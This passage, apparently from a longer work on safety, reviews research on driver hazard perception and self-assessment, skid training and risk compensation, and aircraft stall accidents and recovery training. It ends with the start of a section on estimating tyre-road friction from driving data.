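In the reaction-time test, two viewers may notice the truck at the same moment, but one may click later because merging trucks don't seem very dangerous to them. Reaction time therefore depends both on how well viewers recognise danger and on how dangerous something must seem before they click. The prediction test largely removes the second factor, because viewers have to say what the truck will do whether or not it worries them. Their answers also show what they noticed, while a click could be a response to something else in the scene.

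### What experienced drivers do differently

Eye-tracking studies cited by Ventsislavova and colleagues found that experienced drivers spread their attention more widely than novices and look towards places where hazards are likely to appear. In the prediction test, experienced drivers do better than novices when the screen goes black, but studies that left the final image visible found no difference. This suggests that novices can find the important clue if they have time to search for it, but are less likely to be looking at it when it appears on the road.

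In a pilot of the Czech prediction test with 21 people, experienced drivers chose the right continuation 81% of the time and novices 62%. In the main study of 225 people, experienced drivers did better than novices on both tests. But the researchers had selected clips partly for how well the clips separated the two groups in the pilot. This is normal practice in designing these tests, so the scores don't measure how large the advantage is on a typical drive.

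Other studies have found smaller differences or none. *Comparison of Self-Reported and Computer-Based Hazard Perception Skills*, by Sümer, Ünal and colleagues, found that 65 experienced Turkish drivers responded faster than 43 novices, but experience explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Reaction-time tests in Norway and Singapore found no difference. The Singapore clips lacked the early clues that experienced drivers normally use, which may explain the result. A 2019 comparison in Britain, Spain and China found an advantage for experienced drivers only in the prediction test, although a British study two years later found one in both tests.

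### Test scores and crashes

The largest study of later crashes followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales, Australia. Boufous and colleagues compared how many attempts each driver needed to pass a reaction-time test with police records of crashes over the next 12 months. Raftery and Wundersitz report that, after adjusting for social background, learning experience and behaviour, drivers who had failed at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). Failing at least twice was associated with 2.5 times the risk among men but no increase among women. A single failure did not distinguish safe drivers from unsafe ones.

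A result like this is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting whether an individual driver will crash. If 3% of the drivers who passed first time crashed during the year, about 5.5% of those who failed repeatedly would crash, which still leaves about 94.5% of that group without a crash.

Results from Queensland support the same conclusion. Drivers there who failed the test had to follow restrictions for another year, including a ban on driving in the dark. *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, a summary by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that their crash risk that year was still 25% higher than that of drivers who passed.

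It is less clear how much a compulsory test improves safety. Britain added one to its licensing system in 2002, and Wells and colleagues surveyed new drivers who qualified before and after the change. Later accounts disagree about how much crashes fell in the first year of driving. Raftery and Wundersitz give a 3% reduction in crashes that did not involve low-speed manoeuvres and for which drivers accepted some blame. Horswill (2016), in *Hazard Perception in Driving*, gives 11.3% for crashes on public roads other than low-speed ones, and Ventsislavova and colleagues give 17.4% for crash involvement in general. These accounts describe the crashes differently, which may explain part of the gap. The survey also relied on self-reported crashes, and only about half of the drivers returned the first questionnaire.

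In the Czech study, drivers who had been in a collision responded later than those who had not, but were no worse at predicting what would happen. Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that the difference arises after a driver has seen the hazard, when the driver decides whether to treat it as one. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the collision groups were unequal in size and a history of collisions partly reflects how much someone has driven. Of the 60 experienced drivers who took the reaction-time test, 31 had been in a collision, compared with 10 of the 59 novices.

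### Why the skill takes years to learn

Horswill concludes that hazard perception appears to take decades of driving to acquire. Crash risk falls much sooner. *The development of hazard perception testing* (Grayson and Sexton, 2002) describes a study of about 7,000 new British drivers in which experience alone cut the crash risk of 17- and 18-year-olds by 40% between their first and second years of driving. Drivers may correct their worst weaknesses in hazard perception early and the rest slowly, or much of the early improvement may come from skills other than hazard perception.

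Drivers learn slowly from ordinary driving because hazards are infrequent and the feedback is poor. The Czech researchers found 79 hazards in 17 hours, or one about every 13 minutes. In most such cases, a driver who responds two seconds late still slows down and nobody is hurt, just as if the driver had responded at once. Nobody points out that there was an earlier clue. Grayson and Sexton describe this learning as unstructured and informal, with no guarantee that drivers learn what is best for safety.

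Eighteen 45-second clips take less than 15 minutes to watch and contain as many hazards as nearly four hours of the filmed driving. An instructor can also replay a clip and point out what the viewer missed. This is the main argument for teaching hazard perception with video.

### How accurately drivers rate themselves

With so little feedback, drivers may also find it hard to judge their own skill. Most people in surveys rate themselves as better than the average driver, but this doesn't show which of them are wrong. Some are better, and it is hard to know what each person means by average. Comparing people's ratings with an examiner's avoids both problems.

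Nakai (2011), in *A study on the accuracy of self-assessed driving skill*, compared self-ratings with examiners' ratings for 2,021 candidates at a Japanese driving school. Just after a road test of about 20 minutes, candidates and examiners separately rated the same 19 aspects of the drive from 1 to 5. The table groups these aspects into five skills. A correlation of 1 would mean that candidates' ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the examiners', and 0 would mean no relationship.

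| Skill | Examiners' average | Candidates' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0.24 |
| Vehicle handling | 3.87 | 4.00 | 0.22 |
| Safety checks | 3.97 | 4.18 | 0.24 |
| Choice of speed | 4.15 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Consideration for others | 3.83 | 4.00 | 0.14 |

About 40% of candidates tended to overestimate their skills. They overrated their safety checks the most, which is worrying because safety checks are the skill in the table closest to hazard perception. For signalling, candidates' and examiners' average ratings were identical, but the correlation between their individual ratings was 0.24, so candidates' ratings accounted for only about 6% of the variation in examiners' ratings. Many candidates misjudged their signalling, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average.

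Men rated their own vehicle handling at 4.10, while examiners rated it at 3.88. Women's ratings of their own handling almost matched the examiners'. Candidates over 25 rated themselves more realistically than younger ones did.

The low correlations may understate how well candidates knew their own skill. Nakai included only people who had passed, which narrows the range of skill and makes any relationship harder to detect. The examiners, of whom there were about 30, also differed slightly in their standards.

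Earlier European studies that Nakai reviews found that about half of Finnish and Dutch driving-test candidates rated their skills realistically, while 58% to 70% of Swedish candidates overestimated theirs. Finland had made self-assessment part of its driving test, which might have made its candidates more realistic. But the Netherlands was only beginning to do so, and its candidates rated themselves about as realistically. Dutch candidates had more driving practice than the Finns and failed the test more often, and either might have made them more realistic.

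Studies of hazard perception have found little connection between how drivers rate their own skill and how they perform. In 2001, Farrand and McKenna found no significant relationship between drivers' ratings of their ability and their reaction times to hazards. Women rated their ability lower than men did but detected the hazards just as well. When Sümer and colleagues asked drivers to rate their hazard perception directly, novices' ratings were unrelated to their test scores. Among experienced drivers the correlation was −0.26, so those who rated themselves higher tended to do slightly worse. With only 65 people, though, the true correlation could be close to zero.

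It is also uncertain whether novices are more overconfident than experienced drivers. Barragan and Lee, in *Drivers' Assessment of Hazard Perception*, surveyed 305 American drivers and found that novices were less confident than experienced drivers about detecting and responding to hazards. They concluded that novices judged their skills accurately. But the survey did not test anyone's skill, so it shows only that novices were less confident, as less skilled drivers should be. They may still have been far too confident.

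A better method is to ask for a confidence rating after each clip. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Environmental Conditions on Hazard Perception* describes an experiment that did this with 65 people. Overconfident participants identified hazards less accurately but responded no more slowly, and overconfidence was unrelated to driving experience. If overconfidence was calculated as confidence minus accuracy, its link with accuracy may partly result from the calculation, because anyone who makes more mistakes will look more overconfident unless their confidence falls too.

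### The driver calibration framework

Even experienced drivers may misjudge their own skill. In *Calibration of skill and judgment in driving*, Horrey and colleagues attribute such errors to processing information incompletely, neglecting available information, or giving it the wrong weight. Their framework combines this explanation with models of how drivers adjust to the demands of the moment.

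One of its sources is the *lens model*, a theory of how people judge something they can't observe directly. People rely on cues, and their judgement is accurate if the weight they give each cue matches how informative it is. Drivers can't observe their own hazard perception, but they can notice that they steer smoothly, rarely brake hard and haven't crashed. These cues are easy to observe but give little information about hazards the driver failed to see. A driver who gives them too much weight will become more confident with every uneventful trip.

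The misjudgement becomes dangerous when drivers use it to decide how close to follow or how fast to go. Suppose a driver follows 1.5 seconds behind another car, believing they need one second to notice it braking and respond. They think they have half a second to spare. If they actually need two seconds because they are looking at a phone, they are half a second short and will hit the car in front if both cars brake equally hard to a stop.

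Such a driver has misjudged their present condition rather than the danger ahead. This is why Horrey and colleagues apply the framework to distraction. They also apply it to vehicle automation and the training of novice drivers.

### Training trials

Training reliably raises test scores in the short term. In a trial that Grayson and Sexton describe, three hours of group training with videos brought learners to about the level of experienced drivers. Some of the improvement in such studies may come from practice at the test. In a 2021 Australian experiment, an untrained group took a second test after an hour and improved its typical reaction time by 0.12 seconds.

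Fewer studies have measured what happens on the road. The table shows three trials that Raftery and Wundersitz review and one from *Driver2020*, a British government study (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024). All four had an untrained control group.

| Trial | Training | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 2016 | One 40-minute session | Crashes over 12 months | No overall effect, but fewer crashes among trained men |
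| Roberts and colleagues, 2021 | One session with 8 minutes of training | Crashes over about a year among 5,306 drivers | Fewer crashes where poverty was high, no difference where it was low |
| Horswill and colleagues, 2022 | Six weekly half-hour sessions | Driving recorded by dashcams for two months after training | Less heavy braking and less speeding |
| Weekley and colleagues, 2024 | Three online modules | Self-reported collisions over 12 months | No difference between 769 drivers offered training and 925 controls |

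The two crash reductions are hard to interpret because each appeared in only part of the sample. Researchers who compare enough subgroups are likely to find a difference in one of them by chance. Roberts and colleagues also did not adjust for how much people drove, and young drivers with little money may drive less.

Weekley and colleagues tested the effect of a government offering training to learners, many of whom don't use it. The collision figures include everyone offered the training, so even an effective course might have had little visible effect. Learners who completed at least one module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, which includes hazard perception, compared with 1.37 in the control group. But they had chosen to do the training, so they may have been more diligent to begin with.

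Horswill and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can change everyday driving. Their course included videos of real crashes, expert commentary and exercises to practise on the road. They used dashcams, so they didn't have to rely on what drivers remembered. But the drivers knew that a camera was recording them, and two months is too short to show whether the change lasted. Barragan and Lee cite earlier work in which skills from hazard training had begun to fade within a week.

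The US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a study that tested drivers before training, immediately afterwards and again three months later, while a phone app recorded speeding, distraction and hard braking. The study found a significant improvement from training, but the National Academies recommend repeating it with other groups of drivers and comparing the results with crash records.

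### Knowing a hazard and choosing a margin

The longest follow-up comes from the Netherlands. Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026), in *Training for the unexpected*, analysed simulator records and questionnaires from 2,372 people who had learned to drive between 2008 and 2023. Some had received about four hours of hazard training. The simulator tracked their head movements and told them where to look at intersections. It then put them in situations that tended to cause a crash, such as a truck hiding an oncoming car, explained what had gone wrong and let them try again. The control group used simulators without this training.

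The trained learners needed 39 hours of lessons on the road, compared with 43 in the control group, and 64% passed the driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52%. In their first year of driving alone, however, the two groups reported similar numbers of traffic violations and errors, and about 10% of the trained drivers and 9% of the control group had an accident.

Only 124 trained drivers answered the question about first-year accidents, so training could have roughly halved the proportion of drivers who had an accident or raised it by three quarters. Kuipers and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. Kuipers also works for the company that makes the simulators, though that interest would be more likely to bias the study towards finding a benefit after licensing than towards finding none.

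Kuipers and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing *hazard awareness*, the trainable skill of detecting and anticipating particular dangers, from *risk awareness*, a general and largely unconscious tendency to keep a safety margin. Under the rule for precautions from the section on calibration, training can improve a driver's understanding of a danger without changing their safety margin. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 0.01% chance of hitting someone when passing a parked van at full speed, and training corrects this to 0.1%. If the driver is in a hurry and slows down only when the chance is above 0.2%, they will still pass the van at full speed.

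Drivers' reports of how their driving changed over time fit this distinction. Between the first year after licensing and the most recent one, the average error score fell from 1.44 to 1.15 on a scale of 0 to 12, while the violation score rose from 1.97 to 2.69 on a scale of 0 to 20. Drivers seem to have become more competent while keeping smaller safety margins. They also drove further in the later year, which may explain part of the rise in violations.

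The effect of the training may also have faded, because learners practised the crash scenarios only once, before most of their lessons on the road. Kuipers and colleagues suggest repeating the scenarios throughout the course to test this. Drivers in the dashcam trial sped less after training, which suggests that margins can change. Teaching larger margins directly might also help. Dutch instructors currently encourage learners to drive fluently, and learners who were ready for the exam after fewer lessons later reported slightly more violations.

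### Whether training raises confidence

More skill could make drivers less safe if their confidence grows faster. In the Dutch data, drivers rated themselves against other drivers on a scale of 0 to 4. The rating was 1.88 for those in their first six months of driving alone and 2.16 for those in their second six months. Drivers who rated themselves higher also tended to have more violations in the most recent year, with a correlation of 0.33. Even a crash may do little to lower drivers' confidence. Those who had an accident in their first year rated themselves at 2.39, and those who had not at 2.34, although the study can't show how either group would have rated themselves beforehand.

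There is little sign that the hazard training itself made people overconfident. Trained drivers rated themselves no more highly than the control group did, and they found driving slightly more difficult. The greater difficulty could be useful if it meant they had become more aware of what might go wrong. The training showed them crashes that they had failed to prevent. A course that lets drivers succeed at a difficult manoeuvre may instead make them overconfident, as researchers found with compulsory skid training in some Nordic countries.

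## Practice at the limit: skid training and stall recovery

On a skid course, learners drive on a slippery surface until the car slides, then try to regain control in a place where a mistake does no harm. They may reach the limit of safe driving more often in an hour than most drivers do in years. They might conclude that grip can disappear without warning and that it is better to slow down, or that they can handle a skid.

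### Skid courses in Norway, Finland and Sweden

Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, measured how two Norwegian courses, on driving in the dark and on slippery roads, affected accidents. Neither made any difference when drivers took it as part of their basic training. When drivers took the courses in a later phase, the darkness course reduced their accident risk for a couple of years, while the slippery-road course increased it. This contrast suggests that the content of the courses mattered, since any general effect of extra training should have appeared in both. Driving in the dark has no recovery technique, so that course may mostly have taught drivers how little they could see. But both effects appeared only among men, which makes them less certain.

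Professional drivers do not seem to benefit either. Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to evaluate a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three gave a higher estimate of accident risk after the course, but only one increase was statistically significant. They concluded that the course did not reduce risk, and left open whether it raised it.

Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. Researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had qualified the year before the change, and about three quarters replied. Trained and untrained drivers had similar numbers of accidents on slippery roads. In a separate survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery conditions. The researchers argued that confidence need not make drivers less safe, because safety depends on how they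 use their skills. The results could also mean that drivers gained some skill and used it to drive faster.

An experiment in Stockholm by Nils Petter Gregersen shows that the instructor's aim can affect how learners judge their own skill. Gregersen randomly divided 53 learners into two groups and gave each 30 minutes in a car fitted with equipment that simulates low friction. Instructors trained one group to brake and avoid an obstacle in an emergency as well as possible. They showed the other group that their ability to do this might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the group trained for skill rated its ability higher, but Gregersen found no difference in the groups' actual performance, so the skill-trained group was overconfident by comparison. However, a sample of 53 could easily miss a small difference in skill, and the experiment did not measure crashes.

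Training that emphasises drivers' limits, often called *insight training*, has not yet been shown to prevent crashes. *Evaluation of an insight driver-training program for young drivers* found better attitudes and perceptions of risk after an Australian course, but did not establish an effect on crashes. In Norway, Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) studied an anti-skid course adapted to driver types such as sensation seekers and safety seekers, and found no significant effect on accidents or confidence among 169 students. If half of them took the course and 10% of drivers had an accident in a year, each group would have had only about eight accidents, too few to detect even a fairly large effect.

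According to SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?*, short skid-recovery courses do not work, and may do harm if drivers rely too much on the skills they think they have. Courses in preventing skids do not seem harmful, but drivers who have taken one seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads.

*How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) found that every major review in the previous two decades had concluded that driver training has little or no direct effect on new drivers' collisions. Helman and colleagues made an exception for hazard perception training. They also distinguished *driving skill*, which limits what a driver can do, from *driving style*, which is how the driver chooses to drive. In a 1974 study, licensed racing drivers had worse records on public roads than ordinary drivers. People who take up racing may already like speed, so this does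 not show that training made them dangerous, but their skill evidently did not make up for their style.

Training could also increase accidents without making drivers overconfident. Helman and colleagues note that a course can lead people to get their licence earlier, and so start driving alone at a younger age. This cannot explain the Stockholm result, because Gregersen measured the learners' estimates of their own skill directly.

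### Risk compensation

Drivers who are less inclined to avoid slippery roads after skid training offset some of the safety the training was meant to add. Psychologists call this *risk compensation*. People respond to a safety improvement by driving faster, following more closely or paying less attention, and lose some of its benefit.

Suppose better brakes raise a car's deceleration on a wet road from 0.5 g to 0.6 g. At 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the stopping distance falls from 101 to 91 metres. If the driver then speeds up to 26.8 m/s, the stopping distance returns to 101 metres and the extra margin is gone. The driver arrives sooner and is no more likely to hit an obstacle that appears at that distance. But a collision at full speed would involve 15% more energy, because energy grows with the square of speed.

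In 1982, the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a strong form of the theory, called *risk homeostasis*. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A safety improvement that does not change the target would then have no lasting effect on accidents.

Much of the debate has been about anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the brakes many times a second so that the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis from the same company with and without anti-lock brakes, and found similar accident rates over three years. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes the taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. This is good evidence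 that drivers compensated for the better brakes, although taxi drivers are paid to cover distance quickly and may have more reason than most people to trade extra safety for speed.

Larger studies support only a weaker version of the theory. The US road safety regulator NHTSA found in 2009 that anti-lock brakes had reduced cars' overall involvement in crashes by about 6%, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell, as did those with other vehicles on wet roads, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose. Some drivers may have been going faster, but the brakes also keep the steering working in an emergency, so a panicked swerve that would once have had little effect could now take the car off the road.

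Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning, is harder to reconcile with risk homeostasis. US government analysts estimated in 2007 that it had cut fatal run-off-road crashes by about a third in cars, and by more in light trucks. One likely reason is that drivers seldom notice it. They can feel better brakes every day but may go years without stability control activating, and people cannot easily use up a safety margin they don't know they have. Defenders of risk homeostasis could reply that the target level of risk must have fallen too. Unless someone measures the target independently, that reply would fit any result and make the theory untestable.

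Rasmussen's model of drift explains risk compensation without assuming that people aim for a target level of risk. Pressure to save cost and effort is enough to make them use up a wider safety margin. On this account, a driver with better brakes drives faster and is worse off in one respect, because any recovery from a loss of control starts at a higher speed.

In *Safety III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) describes a similar adaptation as a benefit. She argues that the most effective safety measures raise productivity, because operators who no longer have to worry about causing a tragedy can concentrate more on efficiency. Both descriptions can be right. Driving faster with better brakes is reasonable if the driver knows how much margin they add, but it becomes dangerous when the driver overestimates that margin or when ice removes it.

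### Why recovering from a stall can feel wrong

An aircraft often approaches a stall gradually. As the aircraft slows, its wing produces less lift, and the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to hold height. This increases the angle of attack and adds drag, so without more power the aircraft slows further. Past the critical angle, lift falls and the aircraft begins to sink.

To recover from a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose to bring the angle of attack back below the critical value, even though the aircraft is already losing height. Pulling back keeps the angle too large, but it feels natural because it makes the aircraft climb in normal flight.

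The view from the cockpit can also mislead, because a raised nose can make a falling aircraft look as if it should be climbing. Angle of attack depends on the direction the aircraft is moving as well as where the nose is pointing. If the nose is 10° above the horizon but the aircraft is descending along a path 30° below it, the angle of attack is about 40°.

### Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed while approaching Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The crew had reduced power and lowered the landing gear, and the aircraft lost 50 knots in 21 seconds. At 131 knots, the autopilot disconnected and the *stick shaker* activated, vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The NTSB describes the captain's reaction as "startle and confusion". The captain pulled the nose up to 19°, and the aircraft stalled and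 rolled violently.

The aircraft was still above its stalling speed when the warning began. According to FlightGlobal, the crew had set a switch, intended for icing conditions, that triggers the warning at a speed 20 knots higher. Without it, the warning would have come at about 111 knots instead of 131, which should still be above the stalling speed. Even if the wing stalled at 111 knots in level flight, it would take about 1.4 G to stall it at 131. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) attributes the stall to the captain pulling on the column in response to the warning, and describes the effect of ice as minimal.

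Another device, the *stick pusher*, then moved the column forward to reduce the angle of attack. It activated three times, and each time the captain pulled against it. Designers let pilots overpower the pusher in case it activates by mistake, but here its response was correct.

The accident shows that an accurate, early warning can still fail, because the person receiving it must respond correctly within seconds. The captain may have had little idea that the aircraft was slowing down. The autopilot had been flying until then, and the crew had talked through much of the flight, mostly about things unrelated to flying.

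### Air France 447

Less than four months later, on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute until it was too slow to stay up.

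On Air France 447, the speed reading on the captain's side was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the crew had held the aircraft's usual attitude and power, it would probably have continued safely until the readings returned. Instead, it fell at up to 11,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack between 35° and 45°. AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the stall warning sounded more than 70 times. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew may have thought the warning was false, or mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast. Believing it was too fast would have given them a reason to keep the nose up.

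The stall warning could also mislead the crew. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it could raise the speed enough to restart the warning, and the wrong action could silence it. A pilot who relied on these responses could easily learn to do the opposite of what was needed.

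French courts have disagreed about how much responsibility Air France and Airbus bear for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying the lower court had not considered the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. According to Airways, the ruling listed inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been addressed sooner. Both companies blame pilot error and said they would appeal.

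### Training for an unexpected stall

Before these accidents, airline pilots usually practised only the approach to a stall. An instructor announced the exercise, and the pilot slowed the aircraft, waited for the first warning, then added power and tried to lose as little height as possible. A pilot could do this well without having to recognise a stall or give up height to escape one.

After the Buffalo accident, the NTSB called for pilots to practice fully developed stalls, including unexpected stalls and stalls that begin with the autopilot engaged. It also wanted pilots to experience the stick pusher in a simulator. In 2013, the FAA required US airlines to train their pilots to recover from full stalls and gave the airlines until 2019 to comply.

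Stall recovery is part of *upset prevention and recovery training*. The industry's usual definition of an upset includes unintentionally pitching more than 25° up or 10° down, banking more than 45°, or flying within those limits at an inappropriate speed. The speed criterion is important because the Colgan aircraft, at 19° nose up, was still within the pitch limits. Trainees learn to notice the loss of speed or control early, and to recover if they don't. In the standard stall recovery, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and lowers the nose until the warning stops, and only then levels the wings and adjusts the power.

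Manufacturers build flight simulators from flight-test data, which traditionally covered little beyond the start of a stall. Past that point, the airflow becomes unsteady, and the aircraft may shake, roll to one side or respond sluggishly to the controls. Engineers can extend the simulation with wind-tunnel measurements and the judgement of pilots who have stalled the real aircraft, but the result is less certain than a simulation based on flight-test data. Ground-based simulators also cannot reproduce the sustained forces of a real recovery.

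Unrealistic practice can do serious harm. In 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 lost its tail fin near New York after the first officer repeatedly pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side in another aircraft's wake, and 265 people died. The airline had trained its pilots to recover from upsets in a simulator exercise that temporarily suppressed the effect of the controls. US investigators concluded that this could have led the first officer to overestimate the effect of a wake and how aggressively to respond to it. They cited the training programme and the sensitivity of the aircraft's rudder system as contributing factors.

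Even an accurate simulator may prepare pilots poorly if they know what is coming. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on events such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded quickly and consistently when the events came as they did in normal training, but more slowly and much less consistently when the same events came unexpectedly. A good result in a scheduled test is therefore weak evidence of how the same pilot will respond to a surprise.

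Annemarie Landman and colleagues then tested in 2018 whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty pilots practised dealing with control problems in an aircraft they did not know well. Half were given predictable problems, and the other half varied, less predictable ones. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had trained on the varied problems applied what they had learned more successfully. Each group had only ten pilots, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency. But the result is a good reason to vary the exercises, which should cost airlines little.

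### Automatic limits and warnings

Designers can also make it harder for a pilot to stall the aircraft. On most modern Airbus aircraft, *flight envelope protection* normally prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot can exceed it by pulling hard enough. The stick shaker warns of an approaching stall but does not resist or override the pilot.

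A hard limit is most useful when someone has no time to judge the margin. In January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York. Before landing on the Hudson River, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. Fighter aircraft with automatic ground collision avoidance also enforce a limit, pulling up at the last moment if the pilot does not.

But a hard limit depends on its sensors. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose, which was much harder for the crew to ignore than a faulty warning would have been. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew brought it under control. They later switched off the computers that were supplying the wrong data.

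The better design therefore depends on whether pilots or sensors are wrong more often near the limit. Stalls are rare and several sensors can be checked against each other, so the evidence favours automatic limits for ordinary flying, provided that pilots can recognise a fault and turn the protection off. However, an override also lets pilots overrule the system when it is correct, as the Colgan captain did.

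### The loss of practice

A pilot who never gets near a stall gets no practice at recovering from one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation. When a machine handles everything except the hardest cases, people must take over those cases with less practice than before.

Protection can still make flying safer, even if crews get less practice at recovering from stalls. Suppose that 1,000 flights come close to a stall, and that well-practised crews without protection recover from 95% of them, leaving 50 accidents. If protection works 99% of the time, only ten cases are left for the crew. Even if out-of-practice crews failed in all ten, there would be ten accidents instead of 50.

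The calculation assumes that the protection does not encourage crews to fly closer to the limit. It also assumes that the protection fails independently of other problems, which is often untrue. On Air France 447, the same blocked tubes made the speed readings unreliable, disabled the autopilot and removed the stall protection within moments. The cases left to crews can be much harder than average, so airlines have good reason to train for them even if the protection has already prevented most accidents.

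Skills do not all fade at the same rate. In 2014, Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less and less help from the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. Flying by hand on a clear day may therefore do little to prepare a pilot for a failure like the one over the Atlantic, where the hardest task was working out what was happening.

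Stability control has made skid recovery less important for learner drivers, but it is unclear whether they should practise emergencies in which the system activates. Practice would show them how it feels, but might also persuade them that the system will always keep them safe.

### Whether people have to cross the edge to learn it

Rasmussen wanted people to learn to cope at the boundaries of safe performance, but he recognised that someone exploring a boundary may cross it, and that this may cause an accident if the crossing can't be reversed. A simulator or a skid pad removes most of this danger.

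Leveson accepts that people learn this way, and *Safety III* includes a diagram of operators learning by crossing the boundaries of safe behaviour. She objects to approaches that make safety depend mainly on how operators adapt. She argues that resilience and flexibility must be built into the whole system, and that industries which neglect this tend to have many accidents and blame the operators for them. On this view, Air France 447 would be a lesson about the speed sensors and the stall warning at least as much as about the pilots' practice.

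People can learn where a limit is without crossing it. For example, an angle-of-attack indicator can show a pilot how close the aircraft is to a stall. But a startled pilot who knows the angle may still fail to push the nose down while the aircraft is falling. Practice beyond the limit is most useful for learning to recognise the situation and make that response, and much less useful for estimating how likely it is to occur.

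The case for practicing recovery is stronger in aviation than on the road, perhaps because a driver who is worried about ice can slow down and, once a skid begins, may have only a second or two to use any skill. A pilot in a stall at high altitude may have minutes, but cannot pull over and has to lower the nose to recover. For drivers, a short demonstration of how badly they handle a skid may be worth more than learning to handle one slightly better.

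## How a learning machine can find a limit without repeated failure

Software trained to drive on millions of recordings of safe driving can still have almost no information about where a car loses control. The human driving data in the FollowerStopper study had this gap. Examples from beyond the limit would fill the gap, but collecting them on the road could destroy the car or kill someone.

### Why gentle driving reveals little about grip

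A tyre can brake a car only by slipping a little. *Slip* is the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, divided by the speed of the car. In the brush model, a standard simplification that treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles, the braking force F as a share of the load W on the tyre is

F/W = cs − (cs)²/(3μ) + (cs)³/(27μ²)

Here s is the slip, c is the tyre's stiffness relative to its load, and μ is the coefficient of friction. The formula applies until cs reaches 3μ. Beyond that point the whole contact area slides and the force stays at μW. At small slip the first term is much larger than the others, and it does not contain μ. The table uses a stiffness of 20 and the dry and slippery roads from the first section.

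| Slip | Force on the dry road (μ = 0.7) | Force on the slippery road (μ = 0.2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.039 | 0.037 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.095 | 0.084 | 12% |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 22% |
| 3% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 10.5% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 71% |

A driver who brakes gently, at about 0.1 g, keeps the slip near 0.5%. At 20 m/s, the tyre's surface then moves only 0.1 m/s slower than the car. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, simulates a car whose satellite speed readings have a random error as large as this difference. Averaging many readings would reduce the error, but to estimate grip the software would also need to know the tyre's stiffness. With a stiffness of 18 instead of 20, the force at this slip is about 10% lower even on a dry road, so a soft tyre is hard to tell from a slippery surface. Researchers have long tried to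 infer grip from the slope of force against slip, but according to Ojala, the estimates tend to be noisy, and the slope does not always rise and fall with grip from one surface to another.

Gentle braking establishes a lower bound on friction. If a car brakes at 0.1 g without sliding, the coefficient of friction (μ) between its tires and the road is at least 0.1, but that is true on dry asphalt, snow and ice alike.

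Software that treats such data as informative can give a wrong estimate with too little uncertainty. Ojala tested several estimators on a simulated drive over patches of road with different grip. Four of them updated their estimate of μ continuously, and their average error was between 0.26 and 0.29. Each also gave a range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time, but the ranges did so only 8% to 38% of the time. Ojala then made the same estimators ignore any tyre whose slip was too small to distinguish from zero, because data from such a tyre contain almost no information about grip. The average error fell to between 0.10 and 0.14, and the ranges contained the true value about 89% of the time, which made them somewhat too wide.

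### Widening a flight envelope in steps

At first, a new aircraft's flight envelope is only a prediction. Flight testers begin well inside it, measure how the aircraft responds, and move outward a little at a time.

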